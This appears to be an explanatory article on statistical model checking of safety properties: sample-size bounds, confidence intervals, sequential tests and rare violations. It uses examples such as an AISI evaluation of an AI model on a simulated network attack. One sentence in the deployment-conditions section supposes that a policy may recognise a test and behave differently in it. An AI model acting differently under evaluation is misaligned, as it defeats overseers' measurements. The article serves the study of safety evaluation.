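# Statistical model checking of safety properties: what sampled episodes and visit counts can guarantee

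## Safety properties as probabilities of reaching an unsafe state

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to break a stated requirement. An analyst runs or simulates the system many times, checks each run against the requirement and counts the runs that break it. The method suits systems that involve chance, such as a network that loses messages, a machine whose parts fail or a robot whose wheels slip. Engineers have long simulated such systems, but they did not traditionally use the simulations to reason about formal specifications, which are requirements precise enough for a program to check (Agha and Palmskog, *A survey of statistical model checking*, 2018). Statistical model checking does, and it gives each answer with a margin of error and a probability of being wrong.

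### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model of such a system is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. Each state describes the situation at one moment, and the distribution does not depend on how the system reached that state. An agent, which may be a person, a controller or a learning program, chooses the actions. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. An episode, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run of the system from a start state.

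Suppose an agent moves on a grid of 25 cells, part of which is a pit. The state is the agent's cell, and the 4 actions are steps in the four compass directions. The floor is slippery, so an action can lead to any of up to 4 next cells. The grid has 25 × 4 = 100 state-action pairs (a state and an action available in it), so a complete description lists at most 100 × 4 = 400 transition probabilities.

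Once someone fixes the policy, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. To get the chain's probability of moving from state s to state s′, one averages over the actions that the policy π may pick in s:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the policy takes the agent along the edge of the pit for 20 steps, and at each step the agent slips in with probability 0.005. The agent stays out of the pit for all 20 steps with probability 0.995^20, or about 0.905. The violation probability, the chance that an episode breaks the requirement "never fall into the pit", is therefore 1 − 0.995^20, about 9.5%. (Adding up 20 × 0.005 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because the sum treats an agent already in the pit as if it could fall in again.) A different policy on the same grid gives a different Markov chain and a different violation probability.

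### Bad prefixes, and rules that depend on the past

A requirement is a safety property if every episode that violates it starts with a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the requirement. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this textbook definition. For example, "never fall into the pit" is a safety property because any violation happens after finitely many steps, when the agent falls in, and nothing the agent does later can undo it.

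"The agent eventually reaches the exit" is not a safety property under this definition. No finite record can prove a violation, because the agent might still reach the exit on the next step. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. If the agent must reach the exit within 30 steps, a record of those steps shows whether it did. This difference is important for sampling methods because every sampled run is finite.

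Whether the agent is in the pit depends only on the current state, but other rules also depend on what happened before. Goodall and Belardinelli test their method on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to come up for oxygen. One of their requirements is to surface only when carrying a diver. A submarine at the surface with no divers aboard violates this requirement if it has just come up from below, but not if the game has just started, even though the current state is the same in both cases.

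A deterministic finite automaton supplies the missing history. It is a small machine with a few memory states, and at each step it moves from one memory state to another by a fixed rule, according to what the step shows. Three memory states are enough for the diver rule, starting from "afloat":

| Memory before the step | Submarine now below the surface | Now at the surface with a diver | Now at the surface without a diver |
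|---|---|---|---|
| afloat | submerged | afloat | afloat |
| submerged | submerged | afloat | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

An episode enters the "violated" state only by reaching the surface from below without a diver. It can never leave that state, just as no continuation can repair a bad prefix.

The next move is to treat the game's state s and the automaton's memory q as one larger state (s, q). When the game moves from s to s′, the automaton moves from q to the memory state q′ that its table prescribes, and the pair (s′, q′) inherits the probability of the game's own move. Every pair whose memory part is "violated" counts as unsafe. The result is again an MDP, the product of the original one with the automaton. Goodall and Belardinelli's proof that nothing gets lost turns on the automaton being deterministic. It adds no chance of its own, so each episode of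 the original system has exactly one counterpart in the product, with the same probability. The episodes that break the rule are exactly those whose counterparts reach an unsafe pair. Hence, for any fixed policy,

probability of satisfying the safety property = 1 − probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

The question about whole histories is now a question about reaching certain states, which is a much better understood problem. However, the model is larger, because the number of states is multiplied by the number of memory states. The full version of the first Seaquest requirement, which also forbids running out of oxygen and getting hit, needs an automaton with 5 states. A second requirement, to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, needs 31 states because the automaton has to count the steps. With a counter of that size, the 25-cell grid would become a model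 with 775 states.

The construction works only for regular safety properties, meaning those whose bad prefixes can be recognised with finite memory. Every safety property expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for requirements on sequences, is regular. "Never deliver more parcels than you have collected" is also a safety property, but it is not regular if the number of parcels is unlimited, because no finite automaton can keep count.

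### With and without a time limit

Bounded reachability is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, and unbounded reachability is the probability of ever reaching one. On the grid, the two can differ greatly. If the agent kept walking along the pit, its probability of having fallen in would pass 50% at step 139 and reach 99.3% after 1,000 steps. With no limit on steps, the probability is 1. If the agent instead leaves the edge for good after its 20 steps, the bounded and unbounded probabilities are both 9.5%. Unbounded reachability is difficult to estimate by sampling because a finite run can prove that a violation happened but usually cannot prove that none ever will.

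Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the bounded requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation in which formulas can carry probabilities:

P≥1−Δ(□≤n safe)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "Safe" is a condition on a single state. The box means "always", and the ≤n after it limits "always" to the next n steps, so the part in brackets describes a run in which every state from the present one to the one n steps ahead is safe. The P≥1−Δ in front requires such a run to occur with probability at least 1 − Δ, so Δ is the highest violation probability the designer will tolerate. For the agent at the start of its walk, with n = 20, the formula is true if Δ is 0.10 and false if Δ is 0.05.

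### What exact model checking computes

Exact probabilistic model checking takes a model and a formula of this kind and calculates the probability itself, without drawing a single run. For a bounded horizon the calculation goes backwards. Write x(s, k) for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe. For a safe state, x(s, 0) = 0 and

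x(s, k) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) · x(s′, k − 1)

Beside the pit, the recursion multiplies the previous value by 0.995 and adds 0.005, which gives 0.005, then 0.009975, then about 0.0149, and about 0.095 after 20 rounds. For the whole grid, with a policy that picks a single action in each cell, this takes at most 2,000 multiplications. Without a time limit, the program instead solves a system of equations with one unknown per state. If the policy is not fixed, the program takes the largest or smallest value over the actions at every step to find the highest or lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any policy. The answers are exact apart from numerical error.

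The calculation uses the probability of every transition that can occur under the policy. The designer of a randomised protocol knows these probabilities, but someone who trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) generally does not.

The other obstacle is the size of the transition system. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) give the computation required as a polynomial in that size, multiplied by the horizon and the length of the formula, and judge it too high for high-dimensional settings. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system, because every combination of what the parts are doing is a separate state.

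In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) compared PRISM, an exact model checker, with their own sampling program, APMC, on a workstation with 512 MB of memory. They used the dining philosophers problem, in which people around a table share too few forks and follow a randomised protocol to avoid deadlock. They checked whether, once a philosopher is hungry, somebody eventually eats.

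| Philosophers | States | PRISM, exact (seconds) | APMC, sampling (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10^9 | 12 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10^19 | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10^24 | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not reported | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not reported | out of memory | 8,364 |

Exact checking did much better than sampling with few philosophers, and it still did better with 10^19 states. PRISM can handle models this large because it can use a decision diagram, which stores repeated parts of the transition table only once, instead of storing states one by one. How much this compresses a model depends on how regular the model is, so there is no fixed number of states at which exact methods fail. More memory than a 2004 workstation had would also raise the limit, but each additional philosopher multiplies the number of states by about nine, so a few more philosophers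 would use up a large gain in hardware. The two programs' results were also not quite equivalent, because APMC checked only runs of a set length, between 20 and 148 steps, and returned an estimate with a margin of 0.01.

### Sampling runs instead

Statistical model checking estimates a probability instead of computing it exactly, so the analyst does not have to write out the transition table. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes three steps: simulate finitely many runs of finite length, analyse the results statistically, and report an interval for the probability. The interval may not contain the true probability, but the analyst can make the chance of that as small as she likes. Such a guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the precision ε, the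 largest acceptable distance between the estimate and the true value, and "probably" refers to the error probability δ, the chance that the estimate misses by more than ε.

Younes and Simmons introduced the method in 2002, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, for systems that jump from state to state at irregular times, such as queues. Their procedure needs only sample runs from the system, and the set of states can be infinite. They considered only properties with a time limit, because a simulated run has to stop somewhere. They used a hypothesis test to decide whether a property holds with probability at least θ, with one bound on the chance of rejecting a true claim and another on the chance of accepting a false one. The test keeps drawing runs until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

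Such a test needs many runs when the true probability is close to the threshold θ. Younes and Simmons therefore set a margin on either side of θ and accept either answer when the true probability falls inside it. For example, the agent walking beside the pit stays safe with probability 0.9046, so testing whether that probability is at least 0.90 means distinguishing two numbers less than half a percentage point apart. Testing whether it is at least 0.80 would take far fewer runs.

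Hérault and colleagues estimated the probability itself instead of answering a yes-or-no question about it, with ε and δ chosen beforehand. The analyst can therefore calculate the number of runs in advance, which is not possible with the sequential test. Their program holds at most one run in memory at a time, which is why it could handle more than 30 philosophers. PRISM itself now also estimates probabilities by sampling. Its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends sampling for very large models on which normal model checking is infeasible, because the simulator works from the written description of the model and never builds the model in full.

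Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, compare the two approaches. Sampling works on any system that can be executed, and its runs are independent, so many machines can share the work. But the answer is only probably right, and high accuracy takes a very large number of runs. They also warn about models that combine chance with open choices. A simulator has to settle each open choice somehow, and the count of violations depends on how it does so. On the grid, an agent almost never falls into the pit under a policy that heads away from it and almost always does under a policy that steers for it, so a count over an unknown mixture of the two describes neither policy. The analyst therefore has to fix the policy before sampling any episodes. Ashok and colleagues note that guarantees become significantly harder to obtain when the choice of actions stays open or when the property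 has no time limit.

### Episodes from the system and episodes from a learned model

Counting violations gives the right answer only if the episodes come from the system and policy being checked. Analysts often can't generate such episodes on demand. *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* covers the case where an analyst has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. The analyst can still draw conclusions, but full control over the probability of a wrong result requires the ability to generate episodes on demand.

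Running real episodes can also cause the failures being measured. Measuring the 9.5% on the actual grid means letting the agent fall into the pit about 95 times in every 1,000 episodes. Some uses leave no time for trials. A shield, which replaces an agent's proposed action when it looks too risky, must judge the action before the agent carries it out.

The obvious solution is to learn a model of the system from data and draw the episodes from the model. Goodall and Belardinelli did this in 2023, and they prove one guarantee for episodes from the true system and another for episodes from a learned approximation. With the true system, ε and δ depend only on the number of episodes, not on the number of states. With a learned model, the guarantee also requires the model's distribution over next states to be close to the true one in every state, and closer for longer horizons.

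Suppose the slip probability is 0.004 per step in a learned model of the grid, but 0.005 in the real grid. Over 20 steps, the violation probability is 1 − 0.996^20, about 7.7%, in the model and about 9.5% in the real grid. A thousand simulated episodes will give an estimate near 7.7%, and a million will give one very close to it, with a narrow interval that excludes the true value. Correcting the 0.004 requires more data from the real grid. If the model is a table of observed frequencies, its accuracy depends on the visit counts, the number of times each state-action pair occurs in the real data, which simulated episodes do not increase.

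## Estimating a violation probability by counting episodes

An analyst can estimate a policy's violation probability without a model if she can run the real system under that policy. She runs m episodes and divides the number of violations by m. If the agent on the grid falls into the pit in 70 of 738 episodes, she estimates the probability at 9.5%. To find out how far this estimate can be from the true probability, she treats each episode as a toss of a biased coin that comes up "violation" with unknown probability p.

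### Deriving the number of episodes

Let X_i be 1 if episode i breaks the safety property and 0 if it doesn't, and let p̂ be the average of the m values. If p̂ is too high by ε or more, the differences X_i − p add up to at least mε. For any positive number λ, this is the same as saying that e^(λ · Σ(X_i − p)) is at least e^(λmε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so

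P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λmε) · E[e^(λ · Σ(X_i − p))]

The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor per episode. Because the episodes are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that each of these means is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever p is. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(mλ²/8 − λmε). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, which gives

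P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, credit the coin-toss case to a 1959 paper by Okamoto. The same limit holds for estimates that are too low. By the union bound (the probability that any of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities), the estimate misses by ε or more in either direction with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

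m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 episodes are enough.

| Precision ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 | 381 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional episodes than increasing precision. Making δ fifty times smaller roughly doubles the number of episodes, while making ε five times smaller multiplies it by 25.

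The derivation used three facts about the episodes: each either contains a violation or doesn't, each has the same probability p of containing one, and they are independent. The number of states doesn't matter, because the calculation depends on the system only through p. A system with 10^24 states needs 738 episodes, the same as the 25-cell grid, though each episode may take longer to run in a larger system, as it did with more dining philosophers. The policy can be a lookup table, a neural network or a person, and it can use memory of earlier steps or see only part of the state. The analyst only needs to be able to run it and recognise a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli prove this same bound for episodes from the true system.

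### From an estimate to a verdict

Suppose a designer tolerates a violation probability of at most Δ. Approving a policy whenever its estimate is at most Δ would too often approve policies that exceed this limit. With Δ = 0.10 and 738 episodes, a policy whose true violation probability is 11% would pass about 18% of the time, and one just over the limit would pass almost half the time.

The safe rule is to certify "at most Δ" only if the estimate is at most Δ − ε. The true value is no more than ε above the estimate except with probability δ, and when this bound holds, the true value can't exceed Δ. By the same argument, an estimate of at least Δ + ε justifies concluding that the violation probability is at least Δ. An estimate between these two limits supports neither conclusion. Budde and colleagues state this rule for any interval with a valid guarantee. The answer is yes if the whole interval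 lies on the permitted side of the threshold, no if it lies on the other side, and unknown if it contains the threshold.

For the walk along the pit, where p is 9.54%, an analyst who runs 738 episodes will almost certainly fail to certify a limit of 10%, because the estimate would have to be 5% or lower. She can certify a limit of 15% about two times in three. To be nearly sure of certifying 10%, she needs ε to be at most half the gap between p and 10%, which takes about 350,000 episodes. The number of episodes she needs depends on how close p is to the limit, which she doesn't know beforehand.

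If she only wants to certify, she can ignore overestimates of the risk. The 2 in the formula then becomes a 1, and she needs 600 episodes instead of 738.

The error probability δ limits the share of unacceptable policies that get a certificate, but not the share of certificates that are wrong. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 policies, and 980 of them have a violation probability above Δ. With δ = 0.05, up to 49 of these could pass on average, while at most 20 acceptable policies can. Most of the certificates could then be wrong even though the guarantee holds for every test.

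### Narrower intervals from the same episodes

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every violation probability p, including p = 1/2, where the observed frequency varies most. The frequency varies much less when p is 9.5%. In that case, the chance that an estimate from 738 episodes is off by 5 percentage points or more is below one in 100,000, but the bound guarantees only that this chance is at most 5%. Other methods use the observed count to give a narrower interval.

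The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the values of p that are compatible with the count. With 70 falls in 738 episodes and δ = 0.05, its upper limit is the p at which 70 or fewer falls would happen 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the p at which 70 or more would happen 2.5% of the time. The textbook normal interval, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m), assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. The Wilson interval also assumes a bell curve, but it calculates the spread from each candidate value of p rather than from p̂. Its corrected version is slightly wider to account for counts being whole numbers.

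Statisticians judge such methods by coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true p. A valid guarantee requires coverage of at least 1 − δ for every possible p, not just on average.

| Method | 95% interval for 70 falls in 738 episodes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.5% to 14.5% | at least 95% for every p |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.5% to 11.8% | at least 95% for every p |
| Corrected Wilson | 7.5% to 11.9% | can fall slightly below 95% near 0 and 1 |
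| Textbook normal | 7.4% to 11.6% | can fall far below 95% near 0 and 1 |

Hoeffding's method would need almost 3,900 episodes to give an interval as narrow as Clopper-Pearson's. Clopper-Pearson's saving is proportionally smaller in the worst case, when half the episodes are violations. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *What Are the Odds?* that all three methods other than the normal interval give their widest intervals in that case, so an analyst can choose a sample size for it and be sure of her precision. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate 9,701 episodes with Clopper-Pearson and 18,445 with Hoeffding.

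The corrected Wilson interval's advantage over Hoeffding's bound shrinks as δ gets smaller. At high precision, Hoeffding's bound requires 1.92 times as many episodes for δ = 0.05 but 1.40 times as many for δ = 0.001, according to Meggendorfer and colleagues' formula. They find that the Wilson interval is slightly narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval when p̂ is near one half, but that Clopper-Pearson is narrower when p̂ is near 0 or 1, where violation probabilities usually lie.

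The normal interval is not much narrower than Clopper-Pearson in the table, and it can understate the risk. If a policy has a violation probability of 3% and is run for 100 episodes, there is at most one violation about 19% of the time, and the normal interval then ends below 3%. An interval with a 95% guarantee should end below the true probability about 2.5% of the time. If there are no violations, the normal interval shrinks to the single point zero.

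Meggendorfer and colleagues list the corrected Wilson interval among the methods with guaranteed coverage. Budde and colleagues, whose team includes all three of them, later call it unsound at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. A calculation supports the later view. With 1,000 episodes and a nominal 99% interval, a single violation gives a lower limit of about 0.0033%. If the true probability is just below that, every sample with a violation produces an interval that misses it, which happens 3.2% of the time instead of the nominal 1%. In these cases the interval overstates the risk, so the error would matter little to a designer who only wants to certify safety.

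Some researchers don't require coverage to hold for every p. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared intervals for small tests of language models. They drew true success rates uniformly from between 0 and 1, simulated test results and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. They recommend the uncorrected Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumed probability distribution over p, because they find Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary.

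Their advice suits someone who reports many results and wants to be right 95% of the time overall. It suits a safety guarantee less well, because an average over all success rates gives little weight to the rates near zero that matter for safety. With 1,000 episodes and a true violation probability of about 0.018%, the uncorrected 95% Wilson interval contains the true probability only 84% of the time. Meggendorfer and colleagues also reject Bayesian intervals for general use because they see no justification for any particular prior.

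### What existing tools compute

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. When the number of runs was fixed in advance, 5 of 8 tools used a method with a valid guarantee for probabilities, and 3 of those 5 used the wasteful Hoeffding bound. When the user instead set the precision and the tool decided how many runs to draw, only 2 of 10 used a valid method, and both used Hoeffding. PRISM, for example, did not use a valid method in either setting, because it relied on a variant of the normal interval.

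Most of the invalid procedures for choosing the number of runs recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Even a valid interval then loses its guarantee, because its width depends on the same runs as the estimate. If the first runs happen to contain few violations, the interval around the violation probability becomes narrow early, so the procedure tends to stop when the estimate is too low.

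Budde and colleagues also measured how often such errors occur on 44 benchmark questions about expected rewards rather than violation probabilities. On the worst question, sampling until a nominal 95% interval became narrow produced intervals that contained the true value only 72.3% of the time. For probabilities, they recommend Clopper-Pearson intervals, the default in their tool MODES, with the number of runs calculated in advance for the worst case. The analyst can reduce the number of runs by allocating part of δ to a rough first estimate and using it to choose the size of a second sample.

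### Three and six completions out of ten

When each run is expensive, samples are often much smaller. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes a test of Anthropic's AI model on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10.

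Here the event to count is a completed attack, with the same arithmetic as for a fall into the pit. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 6.7% to 65.2% for 3 completed attacks in 10 episodes, and 26.2% to 87.8% for 6 in 10. Every attack probability from 26.2% to 65.2% is compatible with both results.

Two probabilities can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The two versions together completed 9 of 20 attempts. If both had the same chance of success, those 9 would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The doubling from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement. AISI has other evidence, since the newer version completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had not completed it. If each version had made 50 attempts with the same success rates, the intervals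 would just separate, at 17.9% to 44.6% and 45.2% to 73.6%. However, 50 attempts would be expensive, because each can use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

An analyst whose episodes take a lot of time or money to run will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. A 95% interval misses the truth 5% of the time if she fixes the sample size without looking at the results. Suppose she instead plans ten equal batches, calculates an interval after each one and stops when she likes the result. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses is about 19%, and it approaches certainty if she keeps adding batches. Stopping at a favourable result makes her more likely to stop on one of the misses.

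She can account for the extra looks by dividing δ among them. With ten planned looks and an error probability of 0.005 for each, the union bound limits the total error probability to 5%. Reaching ε = 0.05 at the last look then takes 1,199 episodes instead of 738, but she may stop at an earlier look if the result is already conclusive.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the basis of Younes and Simmons's method, lets an analyst check the results after every episode. She picks two violation probabilities, p0 and a higher p1. Starting from zero, she keeps a running total, adding ln(p1/p0) after each violation and ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative, after each safe episode. The total is the logarithm of how much more probable the results so far would be under p1 than under p0. Under the usual limits, given in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026),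 she chooses p1 once the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and p0 once it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are the intended probabilities of wrongly choosing p1 and p0, respectively.

To certify "at most 10%", she should set p1 to 0.10 rather than centering p0 and p1 on it. With p0 = 0.05 and α = β = 0.05, each violation adds 0.693 to the log-likelihood ratio, each safe episode subtracts 0.054, and the limits are ±2.944. One violation therefore cancels about 13 safe episodes, and five violations in the first 14 episodes are enough for a rejection.

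The guarantee holds however many times the results are checked. The lower limit ensures that any sequence of results ending in a certificate is at most β/(1 − α) times as probable under p1 as under p0. The total probability of all such sequences under p1, whatever their length, is therefore at most β/(1 − α), or 5.3%. So a policy that violates the property 10% of the time gets a certificate at most 5.3% of the time, and a worse policy gets one even less often.

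By Wald's approximation, this test takes an average of 159 episodes when the true violation probability is 5% and 128 when it is 10%. A fixed-size test with the same two error probabilities takes roughly 300. *SReach* (2014) says that Wald's test has the smallest average sample size of any sequential test, which is true when the violation probability is exactly p0 or p1. When the probability is between these values, the test may give either answer. The walk along the pit has a violation probability of 9.5%, which meets the limit, but the test would certify it only about 8% of the time.

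Moving p0 closer to the limit would help such a policy, but a narrower gap requires more episodes. With 0.09 and 0.11 as the two values, the average number of episodes needed when the true probability is 0.09 rises to about 1,200. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) points out that if there is no gap, no fixed number of samples is enough, because the true value can be arbitrarily close to the threshold. The paper's test checks at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor and sets its limits so that the total error stays bounded.

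Wald's test also only decides between two hypotheses about the violation probability. An analyst who wants to estimate that probability still needs a confidence interval, and the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval is no longer valid when the outcomes of the episodes determined when sampling stopped.

### Independent episodes

Hoeffding's proof uses independence to replace the mean of a product with the product of the means. Without independence, the number of episodes can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose nine simulators run in parallel and, by mistake, start from the same random seed. Each produces the same 82 episodes, for a total of 738. These provide only as much evidence as 82 episodes, so the true precision is 0.15 instead of 0.05.

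Partial dependence is more common. If a robot keeps running without a reset, a worn wheel in one episode is still worn in the next. Bowyer and colleagues study a similar problem in language-model tests, where several questions concern the same passage of text and a difficult passage makes them all harder. They find that in small samples, even the standard adjustment of the normal interval for such clusters gives too little coverage. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for samples that form a Markov chain. It requires an estimate of how quickly the influence of past states fades, and the more slowly it fades, the longer the runs must be. Where possible, it is simpler to restart the system completely before each episode.

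Whether episodes are independent also depends on which probability is being estimated. AISI's ten attempts may well be independent for estimating the model's chance of success on that particular network, which is what the interval of 6.7% to 65.2% covers. For estimating its chance of success on networks in general, the attempts form a single cluster.

### A frozen policy

Every episode must also come from the policy that the verdict is about. If the policy keeps learning during sampling and its violation probability falls steadily from 30% to 10%, about 20% of the episodes will be violations, twice the final probability. If the policy changes on a schedule fixed in advance, the interval is still valid for the average violation probability over all versions, because Hoeffding's inequality does not require the probabilities to be equal. If the changes depend on the results of earlier episodes,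 the episodes are no longer independent.

AISI's two results for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model, so a combined figure of 9 of 20 would describe neither version. Epoch AI traces some of the disagreement about the model's abilities to benchmark results for the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing received the stronger April version.

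Choosing a policy by its test results causes a similar problem even if nobody changes the policy afterwards. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies on 738 episodes each and deploys the one with the fewest violations. Luck probably contributed to that low count, so the policy's estimated violation probability is likely to be too low. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee but requires 1,337 episodes per policy. Testing the chosen policy again on 738 new episodes takes fewer episodes in total.

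### Deployment conditions and missed violations

The violation probability is an average over start states, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose that some episodes on the grid start beside the pit, with a 9.5% risk, and the rest start far away, with no risk. If 10% of test episodes start beside the pit, the estimate will be near 1%. If half of the episodes start there in deployment, the true probability is 4.8%. Running more test episodes with the same mixture of start states makes the analyst more confident in the estimate but does not correct the error. To avoid it, she can sample start states as often as they occur in deployment, or estimate the risk from each start state separately and weight the results by deployment frequency.

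The rest of the environment has to match as well. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty, so AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The result also depends on the limit of 100 million tokens, just as the result for the agent on the grid depends on the horizon. AISI expects the model to perform better with a larger token budget. Even a perfect copy of the environment isn't enough if the policy can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

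Finally, the count includes only the violations that somebody or something detects. If a monitor misses a fraction u of the violations and raises a false alarm in a fraction v of the safe episodes, the estimate approaches

q = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

instead of p. With p = 9.5%, u = 20% and no false alarms, q is 7.6%, and a large enough sample will certify a limit of 8% for a policy that breaks it. An analyst who knows that the monitor misses at most 20% of violations can divide her upper limit by 0.8, which turns 8% into 10%. To establish that figure, she can test the monitor on episodes that are known to contain violations. The result is another estimate from a finite sample, and its error probability adds to δ.

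## Rare violations and samples that contain none

Suppose new wheels reduce the agent's chance of slipping into the pit from 0.005 to 0.000005 per step. Its violation probability over the same 20-step walk drops from 9.5% to almost exactly 0.01%. An analyst who wants a precision of ε = 0.01 from Hoeffding's bound runs 18,445 episodes and gets an interval from 0 to about 1%. The interval is correct but nearly useless, because an error of one percentage point, which was small relative to the old violation probability, is 100 times the new one. The analyst can't use the interval to distinguish this policy from one that falls 50 times as often.

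Small probabilities matter when a system runs often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers a million queries a day. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average.

### What a clean sample proves

With a violation probability of 10^−4, a sample of 738 episodes contains no fall 93% of the time. An observed frequency of zero therefore doesn't show that the agent never falls, but the analyst can still work out how large the violation probability could plausibly be.

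If the violation probability is p, then n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. She rules out every p for which this is below 5%. The largest value she can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so her 95% upper limit is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n for large n. The 95% upper confidence limit on the violation probability, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Certifying a violation probability below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level requires about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

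| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit | Upper limit from Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 738 | 0.41% | 4.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.71% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.22% |

The formula is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a count of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025. Its limit is about 3.7/n, so the same certificate requires 36,887 clean episodes. The same calculation applies to a transition that never occurs in a data set.

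A policy has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true violation probability is half the limit of 10^−4, it completes 29,956 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it has to be about 58 times safer than the limit. Starting again after a violation would void the guarantee, as stopping at a favourable result does. The analyst can instead decide beforehand to tolerate a few violations. Allowing two raises the required number of episodes to about 63,000, and the policy at half the limit then passes 39% of the time.

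### The cost of relative precision

An analyst who wants to estimate a small probability, rather than show that it is below a limit, needs an error that is small relative to the probability itself. For an error of at most 10% at p = 10^−4, ε has to be 10^−5. By the normal approximation, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/m). Setting it equal to 0.1p and solving for m gives

m = 1.96² · (1 − p) / (0.1² · p)

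or about 3.8 million episodes. Hoeffding's bound with ε = 10^−5 gives ln 40 / (2 × 10^−10), or about 1.8 × 10^10 episodes, which is 4,800 times as many.

The two numbers differ because Hoeffding's bound always allows for the variance at p = 1/2, which is 1/4 per episode. At p = 10^−4 the variance is 2,500 times smaller, and the number of episodes needed for a given ε falls in proportion. Even at p = 1/2, Hoeffding's bound requires 1.92 times as many episodes as the bell-curve methods, which accounts for the remaining factor.

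A sample of 3.8 million episodes contains about 384 falls on average. For any small violation probability p, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 384 violations. At p = 10^−9, observing that many takes about 384 billion episodes on average.

The figure of 3.8 million is an approximation without a guarantee. A Chernoff bound that accounts for the small variance guarantees the same relative precision with about 11 million episodes if p is at least 10^−4. The analyst usually doesn't know such a lower limit in advance. Budde and colleagues point to AdaSelect and EBStop for this situation, two algorithms that choose the number of episodes during sampling to reach a given relative error.

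### Importance sampling

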